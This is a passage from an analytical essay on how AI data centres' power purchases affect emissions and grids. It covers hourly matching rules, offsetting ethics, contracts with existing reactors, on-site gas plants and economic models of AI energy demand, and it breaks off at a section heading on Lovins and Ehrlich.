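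The size of the wedge depends on how the operator buys its power. Certificates leave all 2,400 megawatt-hours, because the operator's supply does not change. A purchase agreement leaves 1,800, and an on-site plant with enough storage leaves almost nothing. In the model, purchases that leave a smaller wedge also bring about more new capacity. Investors demand a higher return when income is uncertain, so a developer with a guaranteed buyer can afford to build more. The ranking of purchases follows from Golden and colleagues' assumptions about who bears the risk, and they say they have not tested it.

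The model can overstate climate damage because it multiplies the wedge by the marginal intensity and gives no credit for the fuel other plants save when surplus power reaches the grid. On the grid with gas always at the margin, it would attribute 720 tonnes a day to the cluster with the solar farm, although the two together add no net emissions. The wedge is a better measure of the burden on the grid, which needs enough plants and lines to supply the cluster on a windless night, however much solar power it received at noon.

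To look for that burden, the team needed to know when clusters drew more power. Operators don't publish this, so the team used the release dates of large AI models instead. For each release, they identified the company's AI data centres and compared nearby areas with areas that had none, before and after the date. If cases of a problem rose by three near the data centres and by one elsewhere, they would attribute the difference of two to AI. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It works only if both groups of areas would have changed in the same way without the release.

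The data on power quality cover about 70 utilities from 2022 to 2025 and come from a company that puts sensors in homes. The data on generation cover fossil-fuel plants across much of the country from 2021 to 2023, with 19 releases. Golden and colleagues found that:

- power quality near AI data centres fell by an amount that they equate to between half an outage and one outage more each year for an average customer, who normally has about one;
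- a typical fossil plant within 20 miles generated 5 to 6 megawatt-hours more per hour around a release, which could add up to more than 500 gigawatt-hours;
- wholesale prices rose by up to 25% in the most affected zone of the PJM grid.

The price result is the weakest. The 25% increase is for ComEd, the zone around Chicago, and the only other zone with a figure in the paper's tables had an increase of under 2%. The team did not observe either increase but inferred both by dividing the estimated rise in demand by the elasticity of supply, which measures how readily generators produce more when prices rise. The elasticity listed for ComEd is nearly 32, so by this formula a 25% rise in price would require demand to rise by about 800%. Something in the calculation or the units must be wrong.

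Release dates are also a poor proxy for electricity use. A company may finish training months before it announces a model, may train it in a rented data centre elsewhere, and may serve users from dozens of sites. Its chips were probably busy with other work before the release. Golden and colleagues acknowledge the uncertainty about location and repeated the analysis for the few models whose sites or dates they could confirm. When they assigned dates and places at random, the effects disappeared, which is reassuring.

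But the extra generation appeared two months before a release as well as after it. The team attributes the earlier increase to training the model. The same pattern would appear if the areas around data centres had already been growing faster than other areas, in which case the method doesn't work. Their test found no significant sign of such a trend, but it cannot rule one out.

The team also found that power quality improved in areas where data centres had their own plants and worsened where they did not. Only 87 of about 12,500 sites had such plants, and the comparison does not separate gas turbines from solar panels. The comparison supports on-site generation as a way to protect the neighbours' supply, but it is not evidence about clean power. The team also did not compare operators that buy certificates with those that sign purchase agreements. The study therefore gives some evidence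 that AI clusters strain local grids, but very little about whether better contracts would relieve the strain.

### Annual and hourly matching over the long run

The calculation for the solar farm treated the rest of the grid as fixed, but over several years the grid changes, because developers decide what to build according to the prices they expect. *System-level impacts of voluntary carbon-free electricity procurement strategies*, by Xu, Ricks, Manocha and colleagues at Princeton University (2024), models this response by finding the cheapest mix of plants to meet demand, with and without companies that buy clean power voluntarily. Emissions from the whole system fell substantially when companies matched their clean power purchases to their consumption hour by hour. In the long run, emissions barely changed when companies matched the totals over a year, or when they tried to avoid as many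 tonnes of emissions as their consumption caused.

This happens even though companies that match annually pay for real solar farms, because their contracts can displace farms that other developers would have built. Suppose those developers would have kept building until the last solar farm barely made a profit. When the operator in the example contracts for 400 megawatts of solar power, midday electricity becomes cheaper, and developers cancel the least profitable of the other projects because they would no longer make money. The grid ends up with about as much solar power as it would have had without the contract, while the cluster still needs 1,800 megawatt-hours every night. An operator that has to match each hour must also buy batteries, geothermal power or something else that can supply electricity at night, which the market would not have built by itself.

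Matching clean power purchases to electricity use every hour costs considerably more than matching them over a year, and the last few percent cost the most. The premium is smaller where companies can buy from clean plants that can run at any hour.

Another Princeton study, *Minimizing emissions from grid-based hydrogen production in the United States* (Ricks, Xu and Jenkins, 2023), found a similar pattern for factories that make hydrogen with grid electricity, which, like clusters, are large new loads. It modelled the western states and found that this hydrogen could cause more emissions than hydrogen made from natural gas. Requiring the factories to use new clean power from the same region and the same hour cut their emissions to those of a factory with its own clean plant. Hourly matching is easier for a hydrogen factory than for a cluster, though, because the factory can shut down at night.

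Other modellers had found that annual matching worked nearly as well as hourly matching. In *The influence of additionality and time-matching requirements on the emissions from grid-connected hydrogen production*, Giovanniello, Cybulsky, Schittekatte and colleagues (2024) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology traced the disagreement to one assumption. In their model, annual matching led to high emissions if the contracted solar farms competed with farms that developers would have built anyway, and to low emissions if they were built in addition to those farms.

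The effect of a contract therefore depends on what limits construction in a given place. Where the limit is low midday prices, a contract for more solar power mostly displaces somebody else's project. Where developers cannot borrow without a guaranteed buyer, as in the Stony Brook model, a contract can add a new project even if it matches the operator's electricity use only over the year. Models that let every developer borrow on the same terms cannot show this effect, so they probably understate what annual matching achieves. Hourly matching is the safer choice for an operator that doesn't know which case applies.

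Google adopted the stricter test as a goal in 2020, when it said it would run on carbon-free energy in every hour and on every grid by 2030. It had already reported matching all of its yearly consumption with renewable purchases since 2017. *How AI quietly rewrote Big Tech's climate promises* (Cruz, 2026) reports that the hourly share was 66% in 2024 and about 65% in 2025. Google's electricity use rose by 37% in 2025, according to ESG Today's *Google Cuts Operational Emissions, But Says Moonshot Climate Goals “Getting Harder”* (2026), so holding the share nearly steady took a great deal of new clean power. About a third of the company's consumption still had no clean supply in the hour of use, even though its purchases appeared to cover the full yearly total.

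### The dispute over the rules

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol is deciding whether to add hourly matching to its rules. In July 2025 its standards board voted 10 to 1 to consult the public on the change, according to GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Standard Advances* (2025). Under the proposal, a large company could count clean power in its market-based figure only if the power was generated in the same hour as the company's consumption, by a plant that could plausibly deliver it to the company. Most smaller organisations would be exempt, and companies could keep credit for existing long-term contracts. A company with no better data for its unmatched consumption would have to assume that this power came from fossil fuels.

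The operator in the solar example reports zero emissions today. Under the proposed rule it would have to count 1,800 megawatt-hours a day, or about 263,000 tonnes a year at 400 grams per kilowatt-hour. That figure is right for a grid that wastes solar power at midday. Where gas is always at the margin, the operator's net effect is zero, so the figure overstates it. Hourly accounting describes the power a company uses better than annual accounting does, but it still does not measure what would have happened without the purchase.

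Nearly 1,100 people and organisations from 56 countries responded to the consultation, and 62% of them were companies, industry groups or consultants. GHG Protocol reports low support for hourly matching, especially among companies and industry groups, while campaign groups and academics were split. Some critics argued that the figure should reflect what a company buys and need not be physically connected to the power it uses. Others feared that companies would stop buying clean power if the rules became harder to meet. Some supporters wanted to go further and give credit only for purchases from newer projects.

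Apple, Amazon and the electrical equipment maker Schneider Electric were among the companies that asked for the hourly and same-grid rules to be optional, according to *Apple, Amazon, Schneider Electric Warn GHG Protocol that Tougher Scope 2 Reporting*. They argue that companies should be free to support new projects over a wider area, and that strict rules would discourage the long-term contracts that get plants built. Their argument is reasonable if developers are held back by a lack of finance. A new solar farm on a coal-heavy grid can also avoid more carbon dioxide emissions than one beside a cluster in California. Amazon and Meta belong to the Emissions First Partnership, a group of companies that wants the rules to count avoided emissions wherever they occur.

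Google is the clearest example on the other side, at least in what it does. In 2025 it began using certificates that record the hour of generation (Trellis, *Google's AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals*), and it is now expanding their use (Stauffer, 2026, *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy*). Microsoft's position is less clear. Both companies helped develop the standard for hourly certificates that the non-profit EnergyTag maintains, but that doesn't necessarily mean they want hourly accounting to be compulsory.

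In July 2026 the board left the proposal undecided and asked its technical group to work on several market-based reporting methods that reflect different views of how purchases help the climate. Argus Media's *GHG Protocol faces pushback on scope 2 reforms* (2026) reported that a second consultation would follow later that year and that GHG Protocol expected to publish the new standard in 2027. Alongside the first consultation, which opened in October 2025, GHG Protocol also sought views on consequential methods, which measure how a decision changes emissions (GHG Protocol, 2025).

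The Science Based Targets initiative, which checks companies' climate targets, will require major energy users to disclose how closely their consumption matches renewable generation hour by hour. Wright (2026), in *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs*, expects that some of Britain's largest businesses may have to review the tariffs they buy. The disclosure rule wouldn't oblige companies to match every hour, but it would let outsiders see a figure like Google's 65% for other operators.

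### Preventing a harm or paying for it

Suppose an operator buys clean power carefully, contracting with a new solar farm on a grid where gas plants meet any extra demand, day and night. Those plants still burn more fuel every night because of the operator's cluster. Has the operator avoided harming people, or harmed them and then made up for it? The answer matters because most people think a careful driver is better than one who runs over a pedestrian and pays the hospital bill.

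John Broome thinks people have a duty of justice to cut emissions and can meet it by offsetting. In *Climate Matters* (2012) he argues that someone who causes a tonne of gas to enter the atmosphere, and also causes a tonne less to enter it from elsewhere, adds nothing on balance and so does no harm through the climate. On this view offsetting prevents the harm rather than compensating for it. Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere within a year or two and stays for centuries, so a tonne from a power plant in Virginia at midnight has almost the same effect on people as a tonne from one in Ohio at noon.

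Broome's argument works only if the purchase really subtracts emissions. A solar farm meets that condition if it is on the right grid and was built because of the operator's contract. An unbundled certificate does not, because buying one doesn't make any plant burn less fuel. The certificate isn't compensation either, because the money goes to the owner of a wind farm and not to the people who suffered the loss.

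Weather is chaotic, so moving a tonne of emissions from midnight to noon may lead, decades later, to different storms that hit different towns. Nobody can promise that the particular people whom the night-time emissions would have harmed are safe, but the operator can say that it has not increased anybody's *risk*.

Christian Barry and Garrett Cullity examine arguments of this form in *Offsetting and Risk Imposition* (2022). They conclude that someone who imposes an excessive risk on others can sometimes, but not always, make the conduct as a whole permissible by also reducing risk by the same amount.

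Offsets differ in whether they leave some people worse off for the sake of others. A man who speeds through one village and pays for a crossing guard in another may leave the total number of expected accidents unchanged, but the people in the first village can still complain, because they face more danger and got nothing in return. A woman who pours a pollutant into a reservoir and filters out the same amount before anybody drinks has exposed nobody to it.

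A solar farm can cancel a cluster's carbon dioxide emissions but may only move its air pollution from one group of people to another, because nitrogen oxides and soot harm people downwind of the plant that emits them. If the cluster makes a gas plant run harder every night and the solar farm makes a different plant run less at noon, the first plant's neighbours breathe dirtier air and the second plant's neighbours breathe cleaner air. Clean supply in the same hour and on the same part of the grid would protect the first group, which is a reason to prefer hourly matching even where the carbon dioxide cancels.

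Suppose there is an even chance that the solar farm would have opened without the contract. The expected reduction in emissions is then half what it would be if the farm were certain to be additional. Contracting for two farms makes up the difference if the doubts about each farm are independent, since over many purchases about half will turn out to be additional. But if the Princeton researchers are right about how developers respond, the doubt applies to all such contracts at once, and twenty farms that each displace somebody else's farm reduce emissions no more than one does.

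The case is also weaker when a cluster starts up before its clean power plant opens, which can happen because operators often sign agreements years ahead. If the 100-megawatt cluster runs for two years before its farm is ready, on a grid where gas plants meet the extra demand, it adds about 700,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The operator could make up for this later by paying for more clean power than the cluster uses, but people would bear a somewhat higher risk in the meantime.

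Whether the operator has added emissions depends on the baseline. It has added none compared with a world that has neither the cluster nor the farm, but 960 tonnes a day compared with a world in which it paid for the farm and did not build the cluster. Broome distinguishes justice, which requires the operator not to harm others, from goodness, which concerns making the world better. The first baseline is the right one for judging harm, because failing to make the world better doesn't injure anyone. The farm alone would be better for the climate, but whether the operator should do more good with its money is a separate question. Broome thinks that people who want to do the most good with a given sum can often find better uses for it than cutting emissions.

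## Whether AI demand adds clean power or takes it from others

An operator whose contract gets a wind farm built can say that its cluster adds nothing to the world's emissions. Some critics reply that clean power is scarce, so if the cluster uses it, someone else has to burn gas instead. If they are right, careful purchasing changes who can call their electricity clean but does not reduce total emissions.

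### The scarcity objection

Bender, Gebru, McMillan-Major and colleagues (2021) briefly applied this objection to AI in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a well-known critique of the race to build larger language models. They accept that some of the electricity behind these models is renewable, but write that renewable power also has environmental costs and that data centres with growing computing needs "take away from other potential uses of green energy".

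Two Swedish officials made a fuller version of the argument later that year, about bitcoin. Many bitcoin miners, companies that run computers around the clock to earn new coins, had moved to northern Europe after China drove them out. Erik Thedéen, the head of Sweden's financial regulator, and Björn Risinger, the head of its environmental protection agency, wrote that mining in Sweden had grown by several hundred percent between April and August 2021 and was using about 1 TWh a year, as much as 200,000 homes. They asked the European Union to ban the most energy-intensive method of mining. Their complaint was that Sweden needed its renewable power to make steel without coal, manufacture batteries and run electric vehicles. They did not claim that the miners' power was dirty.

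The objection holds only if the supply of clean power does not grow when demand does. In Sweden in 2021 that was nearly true. A cryptocurrency mining company can fill a warehouse with computers in a few months, while a wind farm takes years to plan and build, and the country's dams and reactors could not produce much more. Sweden also had net exports of about 25 TWh a year, so the miners' consumption left less clean power for its neighbours.

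Over a longer period supply can respond, and the objection becomes a matter of degree. Suppose that each extra kilowatt-hour a cluster uses leads to *s* kilowatt-hours of extra clean generation. Then

extra fossil generation = energy used × (1 − *s*)

A 1 GW cluster uses 8.76 TWh a year. If *s* is 0, fossil plants generate all of it, which adds 3.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide at 400 grams per kilowatt-hour. The sourcing argument then fails, because the operator's choice of supplier would make no difference to emissions and only the amount of electricity it used would matter. If *s* is 0.65, the cluster adds 1.2 million tonnes. If *s* is 1, it adds none, and the scarcity objection fails.

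### Contracts with existing reactors

The objection is strongest when an operator buys power from a nuclear plant that is already running. Suppose a reactor has been supplying 1 GW to a grid where gas plants meet the rest of the demand. If an operator buys all of the reactor's output, gas plants have to generate another gigawatt for everyone else. Emissions rise by the same 3.5 million tonnes a year as if the operator had bought ordinary grid power.

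The best-known dispute is about the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In 2024 Amazon bought a data centre campus beside it, planning to take up to 960 megawatts directly from the plant, nearly two-fifths of its output. Two utilities, Exelon and American Electric Power, objected that the campus would rely on the grid without paying its share, which could cost other customers up to $140 million a year. PJM's market monitor warned that if other reactors made similar deals, more expensive plants would have to replace them on the grid and prices would rise. Federal regulators refused to let the direct supply grow from 300 to 480 megawatts. In 2025 Amazon and the plant's owner, Talen Energy, agreed on a larger contract for up to 1,920 megawatts, delivered through the grid. The new contract addressed the complaint about who pays for the network but not the scarcity of power, because the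 reactors generate no more than before.

Defenders of these contracts say the deals keep reactors open. This argument is somewhat persuasive for the Clinton plant in Illinois, which nearly closed in 2017 before the state agreed to subsidise it. In 2025 Meta contracted for the plant's entire output of about 1,100 megawatts for 20 years from 2027, when the subsidy ends. But electricity demand is now rising quickly, and a federal tax credit supports existing reactors until 2032, so Clinton might well have stayed open without Meta.

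Contracts that restart a closed reactor add clean power, because the reactor was producing nothing. Microsoft has agreed to buy the output of an 835-megawatt unit at Three Mile Island, which closed in 2019, and Google has a similar agreement for a 615-megawatt plant in Iowa. Some deals mix old and new supply. Under contracts that Meta signed with the power company Vistra in January 2026, about 2,200 megawatts come from reactors already running, and 433 megawatts, about a sixth of the total, come from upgrades that increase their output.

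These mixtures make the headline figures for corporate purchases hard to interpret. The Business Council for Sustainable Energy, an American trade group, reports that companies signed contracts for a record 29.5 GW of zero-carbon power in 2025, and that technology companies were buying a growing share from nuclear, hydroelectric and geothermal plants. Some of those plants have been running for decades.

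### What has been built

Clean capacity in the United States is growing. Developers completed 54 GW of new power plants and storage in 2025, the most in more than two decades, according to BCSE. This included 27 GW of solar, about 6 GW of wind, 15 GW of batteries and 5 GW of gas. In July 2026, S&P Global (2026) expected developers to add more than 90 GW that year, including 51 GW of solar, 13 GW of wind and 26 GW of storage. It expected gas to add only 1.7 GW after closures.

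Capacity is a poor guide to how much energy new plants will supply, because solar farms generate nothing at night and batteries only store what other plants produce. If solar farms average 25% of their maximum output and wind farms 35%, those completed in 2025 will generate about 78 TWh a year. American generation rose by 3% that year, or roughly 130 TWh. The new solar and wind farms cover about 60% of that growth, and coal and gas plants had to meet much of the rest. The farms expected in 2026 would generate about 150 TWh a year, enough to cover another year of similar growth.

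But this does not mean that *s* is close to 1. Without the added demand from clusters, a new solar farm would have replaced coal or gas power already in use. The farm counts as a response to AI only if it would not otherwise exist. *US Clean Power Rises With Data Centers* (2026), by the energy research firm BloombergNEF, attributes the record additions to demand from data centres and to tax credits. Congress voted in 2025 to end the credits for wind and solar farms that start construction after 4 July 2026, unless they are running by the end of 2027, so many developers were hurrying to finish for reasons unrelated to AI.

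Google reported that 25 clean energy projects it had contracted with, totalling about 2.5 GW, began operating in 2024, and that it signed contracts for more than 8 GW that year. If those 25 projects average 30% of their maximum output, they would generate about 6.6 TWh a year, roughly as much as Google's annual electricity use grew in 2024. Some of them might have found another buyer, so Google's contracts may not have added all of that supply.

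### The early-buyer argument

Some people think that AI companies can bring about more clean power than they use. New technologies are expensive at first and get cheaper as manufacturers gain experience. The price of solar panels, for example, has fallen by roughly 20% each time the total capacity ever built has doubled. Early buyers pay for the experience that lowers the price for later buyers. If AI companies are early buyers of a technology that becomes cheap, *s* could exceed 1 in the long run, because other customers would build clean plants that they could not have afforded before.

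An early purchase helps more when less capacity already exists. The world has roughly 3,000 GW of solar panels, so buying another 10 GW would cut their price by about a tenth of one percent. Far less capacity exists for geothermal power from deep hot rock. Google supported Fervo Energy's 3.5-megawatt pilot plant in Nevada, which began operating in 2023, and later made a 115-megawatt deal with NV Energy. Going from 3.5 to 115 megawatts takes five doublings. If each doubling cut geothermal costs by the same percentage as it has for solar panels, costs would fall by two-thirds.

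It is far from certain that early purchases will make new reactors cheaper. Reactors in the United States and France became more expensive as companies built more of them, partly because safety rules changed and designs varied. Google, Amazon and Meta have all backed new kinds of small reactor, but Google's first ones, from Kairos Power, are not due until around 2030. So far the early-buyer argument rests on one small geothermal plant, many contracts, and solar and wind farms, where the extra experience hardly matters.

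The IEA expects renewables to meet 45% of data centres' extra demand through 2035 and nuclear plants to meet 20%. That implies an *s* of at most 0.65, and less if some of these renewable and nuclear plants would have opened anyway.

### Gas plants beside data centres

In the United States the most visible response to AI demand is a rush to build gas plants. Connecting to the grid can take years because planners must study what new lines and transformers each customer needs, and developers can often install their own generators much sooner. David Pomerantz, who runs a utility watchdog that favours renewables, told Day and Chediak that companies are "sort of agnostic if it is clean or dirty" as long as they get power fast. Most estimates of the resulting emissions assume developers will build everything they have announced.

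BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (November 2026), commissioned by Bloomberg Philanthropies, estimates that the announced plants would add emissions equal to 10% of the American power sector's 2025 total. Its summary also puts the plants' emissions at 345 million tonnes a year, which would be about 23% of that total, and does not explain the difference. The 10% may be the net increase, after subtracting what the grid would have emitted to supply the same data centres.

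Other estimates are higher or lower, depending mainly on how much the plants run. Day and Chediak (2026), in *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%*, assumed that the 99 plants on an earlier BloombergNEF list, with a capacity of 126 GW, would run at 60% of capacity. They estimated emissions of 318 million tonnes, about a fifth of the power sector's 1,485 million. Wittenberg (2026), in *US data center power plants' emissions could rival Australia's, report says*, reports that the Environmental Integrity Project, a watchdog group, identified 74 projects totalling 143 GW and estimated their greenhouse gas emissions at 662 million tons, as much as Australia emits.

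The two estimates seem to differ because they are based on different levels of plant output. At 60% of capacity, the 126 GW would generate 662 TWh a year, so Day and Chediak's estimate works out to about 480 grams of emissions per kilowatt-hour. If the watchdog's tons are American short tons, its estimate also comes to 480 grams, but only if the plants run at full output in every hour of the year. That is unlikely, because such sites need 30% to 70% spare capacity, so their generators could average at most 59% to 77% of full output.

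Many of the proposed plants will also never be built. Martos, in *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double* (Global Energy Monitor, August 2026), counts 189 GW of gas capacity in development for American data centres, of which 16.9 GW is under construction. At 60% of capacity and 480 grams per kilowatt-hour, the plants under construction would emit about 43 million tonnes a year, or 3% of the power sector's total. Manufacturers cannot build turbines fast enough for every project, and some developers are proposing sites without a customer. BloombergNEF notes that one Ohio utility's list of large customers waiting to connect shrank from more than 30 GW to 13 GW after the utility required them to commit money. BloombergNEF's count of 181 GW, 165 GW of it in the United States, is likewise not a forecast, according to EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity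 Alongside Data Centers* (2026).

The plants that do get built tend to be inefficient. The best gas plants, called combined cycle, use their exhaust heat to drive a second, steam-powered turbine. A simple-cycle plant lets that heat escape, so it burns more gas per kilowatt-hour. According to *Off-grid data centers have 60-80% higher emissions* (Hausfather, 2026), simple-cycle turbines account for around 46% of planned off-grid data centres, and piston engines, which often leak unburnt methane, for around 34%. Hausfather recommends connecting data centres to the grid instead.

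An off-grid cluster running on gas is already wrong under the sourcing argument. The scarcity objection adds nothing, because the cluster takes no clean power from anyone. The gas boom does show that clean supply is not growing fast enough to meet all the new demand. BloombergNEF reports that renewables have played an extremely limited role in on-site supply, because they need more land than gas and cannot generate power on demand.

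### Why temporary plants may stay

Some operators describe their gas plants as a bridge until they can connect to the grid. Musfika Mishi, a BloombergNEF analyst, warns of "fossil fuel lock-in", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*.

An operator can get locked into gas even if grid power is cheaper. Suppose power from an on-site gas plant costs $80 per megawatt-hour, with $45 for building the plant and $35 for fuel and upkeep, while grid power costs $60. If both were available at the start, the operator would choose the grid. But if it has to wait four years for a grid connection and builds the plant in the meantime, the $45 is already spent or owed when the connection arrives. The operator then compares $35 with $60 and keeps burning gas. Clean power would have to cost less than $35 to displace the plant.

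The calculation changes if the operator can sell the generators. Trailer-mounted turbines are easy to move and keep much of their value while they are in short supply. If selling them brought in the equivalent of $30 per megawatt-hour, staying on gas would in effect cost $65, and the operator would switch. Lock-in is therefore a bigger risk with large permanent plants, and with any plants once the turbine shortage ends.

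### The PJM queue and Meta's plants in Louisiana

Utilities and independent power companies are also planning gas plants that will feed the grid. Companies that want to connect a new plant join a waiting list called an interconnection queue. In August 2026 PJM accepted 715 proposals totalling more than 200 GW, and gas plants made up nearly half of that capacity. Kevin Kircher, an energy modeller at Purdue University, calculated that building everything in the queue would raise the fossil share on PJM's grid from 61% to 67%, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), again summarising *MIT Technology Review*.

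The queue shows what companies hope to build, but only about a seventh of the capacity that applied to connect to American grids between 2000 and 2018 was operating by the end of 2023. Gas projects have usually been more likely than solar or wind projects to be completed, so gas could make up a larger share of what gets built than of the queue. Even so, half of the queue is not gas, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that clean supply cannot grow at all.

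Plans for gas power at Meta's Hyperion campus in rural Louisiana grew quickly. State regulators approved three gas plants for it in 2025, and in March 2026 Meta agreed to pay the utility Entergy to build seven more, which regulators still had to approve at that point (Blum, 2026, *Meta orders 10 gas-fired power plants for its Hyperion AI campus*). The ten plants would have a capacity of 7.5 GW and increase Louisiana's generating capacity by more than 30%. Blum put their cost at nearly $11 billion, and by August *Data centers' AI boom spurs new natural gas power plans* (Singerman, 2026) gave a figure of $12.9 billion.

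Meta also agreed to help fund up to 2.5 GW of renewables and batteries. Even if all of that were solar panels, they would generate about 5.5 TWh a year, while the gas plants would generate 39 TWh at 60% of capacity, about seven times as much. That would put *s* at roughly 0.12 for this campus, or lower if some of the money goes to batteries.

Meta's contract lasts 15 years. Critics told Blum that other customers could have to pay for the plants if Meta needs less power after that. Entergy says the deal will save its customers billions of dollars. The plants could also keep burning gas after the contract ends. *MIT Technology Review* adds that Meta's emissions rose 45% in a year, and that the company is "reevaluating" its goal of net-zero emissions by 2030.

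### How more clean power can increase fossil use

So far *s* has been fixed, which assumes that a cluster's size does not depend on its power supply. Gui and Dai drop that assumption. In their model, more clean power can lead an AI company to build a larger system, which then needs fossil power as well.

Two parties act in turn. A policymaker, who stands for all the public decisions that affect investment, chooses an amount *y* of clean generation to dedicate to AI. An AI company then chooses how capable its system should be, on a scale *x* from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best that current methods allow. Reaching capability *x* takes

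energy = *k* × *x*^(1+α)

where *k* is the energy needed at the frontier (*x* = 1) and α is zero or more. If α is 1, half the capability takes a quarter of the energy. The company earns θ*x*^λ, where θ is the value of a frontier system and λ measures how steeply value rises with capability. Clean power costs the company less than fossil power but is limited to *y*, so it uses all the clean power first and buys fossil power for the rest.

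The outcome depends largely on whether value grows faster than energy need, meaning that λ is larger than 1 + α. Income per kilowatt-hour is proportional to *x*^(λ−1−α). If λ is larger, each kilowatt-hour earns more in a more capable system, so a company that finds fossil power profitable at all has a reason to go all the way to the frontier. If λ is smaller, each kilowatt-hour earns less as the system grows, and the company stops when the income from further growth no longer covers the cost of power.

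Suppose a frontier system needs 100 TWh and is worth $12 billion, α is 1, and clean power costs 5 cents per kilowatt-hour while fossil power costs 15 cents. The table compares a market where value grows quickly (λ = 3) with one where it grows slowly (λ = 1).

| Clean power available | Value grows faster than energy need | Value grows more slowly than energy need |
|---|---|---|
| 10 TWh | The company builds nothing | Uses 16 TWh, of which 6 are fossil |
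| 40 TWh | Uses 40 TWh, all clean | Uses 40 TWh, all clean |
| 50 TWh | Uses 100 TWh, of which 50 are fossil | Uses 50 TWh, all clean |
| 100 TWh | Uses 100 TWh, all clean | Uses 100 TWh, all clean |

In the fast-growing market, increasing the company's clean power from 40 to 50 TWh raises its fossil use from zero to 50 TWh. A frontier system needs 100 TWh. With 40 TWh of clean power, the company would have to buy 60 TWh of expensive fossil power to run one, so it makes slightly more by staying small. With 50 TWh, the frontier system is more profitable. The extra clean power therefore leads the company to burn fossil power that emits 20 million tonnes, at 400 grams per kilowatt-hour. If a carbon tax raised the cost of fossil power to 25 cents per kilowatt-hour, the company would use only its 50 TWh of clean power and emit nothing.

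The policymaker could prevent the jump by providing all 100 TWh, but the last units of clean capacity cost the most. Gui and Dai also assume that capable AI helps people adapt to climate change, for instance through better forecasts. As the climate worsens, the policymaker has more reason to want a frontier system, but once there is enough clean power to make one profitable, adding more only replaces fossil power. The policymaker therefore stops short of full clean supply and fossil use continues, which they call an "adaptation trap". If a system's value grows more slowly than its energy need, more clean power makes a more capable system worth building, so the same motive can lead to fully clean supply.

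A fast-growing market can still end up using only clean power if the last units of clean capacity are cheap enough or a frontier system is not very valuable. Fossil fuel use persists even in a slow-growing market if a frontier system is very valuable and clean capacity is expensive.

Cheaper renewables do not necessarily help. In a case based on China, Gui and Dai suppose that AI lowers the cost of building clean capacity by about 10%. The trap then sets in at 38% lower climate pressure. The policymaker builds more clean capacity in the trap than it would have without the saving only if the saving exceeds about 14%.

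Gui and Dai estimate 1 + α at about 2.5, and λ at 3.5 for the United States, 3.2 for China and 2.0 for the European Union. Each estimate of λ uses only three yearly observations, and they say that other methods can reverse the classification of China and the EU, but not of the United States. In the United States, dedicated renewables meet only 0.6% of AI's demand.

That figure is somewhat doubtful. In the American case, each extra kilowatt-hour of clean power brings benefits of about 8 cents, mostly from replacing more expensive fossil power. Adding another costs about 7 cents once 1 TWh is in place, 8 cents at 2 TWh and 47 cents once clean power covers all 326 TWh of demand, so the model's policymaker stops at about 2 TWh. Valuing climate damage at the EPA's $190 a tonne, instead of the model's $40, would raise the clean share only to about 2%. The estimate of how steeply costs rise is based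 on a comparison of four large Chinese solar projects. In addition, the price the AI company pays for clean power is based on purchase agreements, which already cover the cost of building the plants, so the model appears to count construction twice.

The 29.5 GW of clean power that American companies contracted for in 2025 would generate dozens of times the model's 2 TWh each year, though some of it comes from old plants and many of the buyers have nothing to do with AI. The model's mechanism is still plausible, and Hyperion, where Meta is funding new renewables and far more new gas, looks like an example of it. But the 0.6% is not a forecast, and because the model leaves out every other electricity customer, it cannot be used to tell whether AI takes clean power from them.

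### Emissions from AI data centres to 2030

Gui and Dai let AI's growth depend on its power supply. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (Xie, Bistline and colleagues, November 2026) instead takes the growth from companies' plans and examines how quickly the power will get cleaner. Xie, Bistline and colleagues compiled a list of 9,946 data centres worldwide from public records and used evidence such as power density and liquid cooling to identify the ones built for AI. They then estimated each site's electricity use and multiplied it by the carbon intensity of its local grid, or of its own generators where it has them.

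AI data centres used an estimated 57 TWh of electricity in 2024 and caused an estimated 20.4 million tonnes of emissions. Under governments' current policies, they are projected to use about 250 TWh and cause 68.7 million tonnes in 2030. Average emissions per kilowatt-hour would fall by 23%, from about 357 to 275 grams, but would have to fall by 77% to keep total emissions level while electricity use rises more than fourfold. Even if every country's grid followed a path to net zero by 2050, emissions in 2030 would be 48.3 million tonnes, 2.4 times the 2024 level.

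Under current policies, emissions from AI data centres fall in only 6 of the 80 countries and American states in the study. One is Oregon, where AI's electricity use nearly doubles but the grid's emissions intensity falls by about three-quarters. In Texas, emissions rise as AI's electricity use grows from 6 to 51 TWh. If the grid did not get cleaner, the state's AI data centres would emit about 17 million tonnes in 2030. Cleaner grid power would cut this to 10 million, but on-site gas generators, which supply data centres that would otherwise have used the grid, bring it back up to 16 million.

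Xie and colleagues expect on-site generation to supply a fifth of the electricity that American AI data centres use in 2030. This matters more as the grid gets cleaner. On the net-zero path, the extra emissions from using on-site power instead of the grid make up 35% of AI data centres' emissions worldwide, more than all the AI data centres outside the United States emit. The projection assumes that sites keep their planned generators through 2030, although some may switch to the grid earlier. It also leaves out methane leaks, which would raise the estimated emissions from gas.

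Xie and colleagues' American results resemble the fast-growing market in Gui and Dai's model, with energy use rising several-fold and fossil plants still supplying much of it. But the results don't confirm the model, because Xie and colleagues assume that companies carry out their plans whatever power costs.

The projection also cannot settle the objection that AI clusters take scarce clean power from others. It assumes that each grid gets cleaner at the same speed whether or not the clusters are built, and it assigns each grid-connected site its grid's average carbon intensity. If demand from AI companies leads to wind farms and reactors that would not otherwise be built, the clusters cause fewer emissions than projected. If the clusters instead use clean power that would have replaced coal, they cause more, and the extra emissions are counted under other customers.

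## Cheap clean power put to harmful uses

Even if new solar farms and batteries on the same grid cover an AI cluster's consumption in every hour, without power plants burning more gas to supply other customers, people can still use the cluster to write fraudulent emails or help an oil company find more oil. Long before AI clusters existed, environmentalists warned more generally that clean, cheap and abundant energy could be a disaster because of what people would do with it.

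### Lovins and Ehrlich in the 1970s

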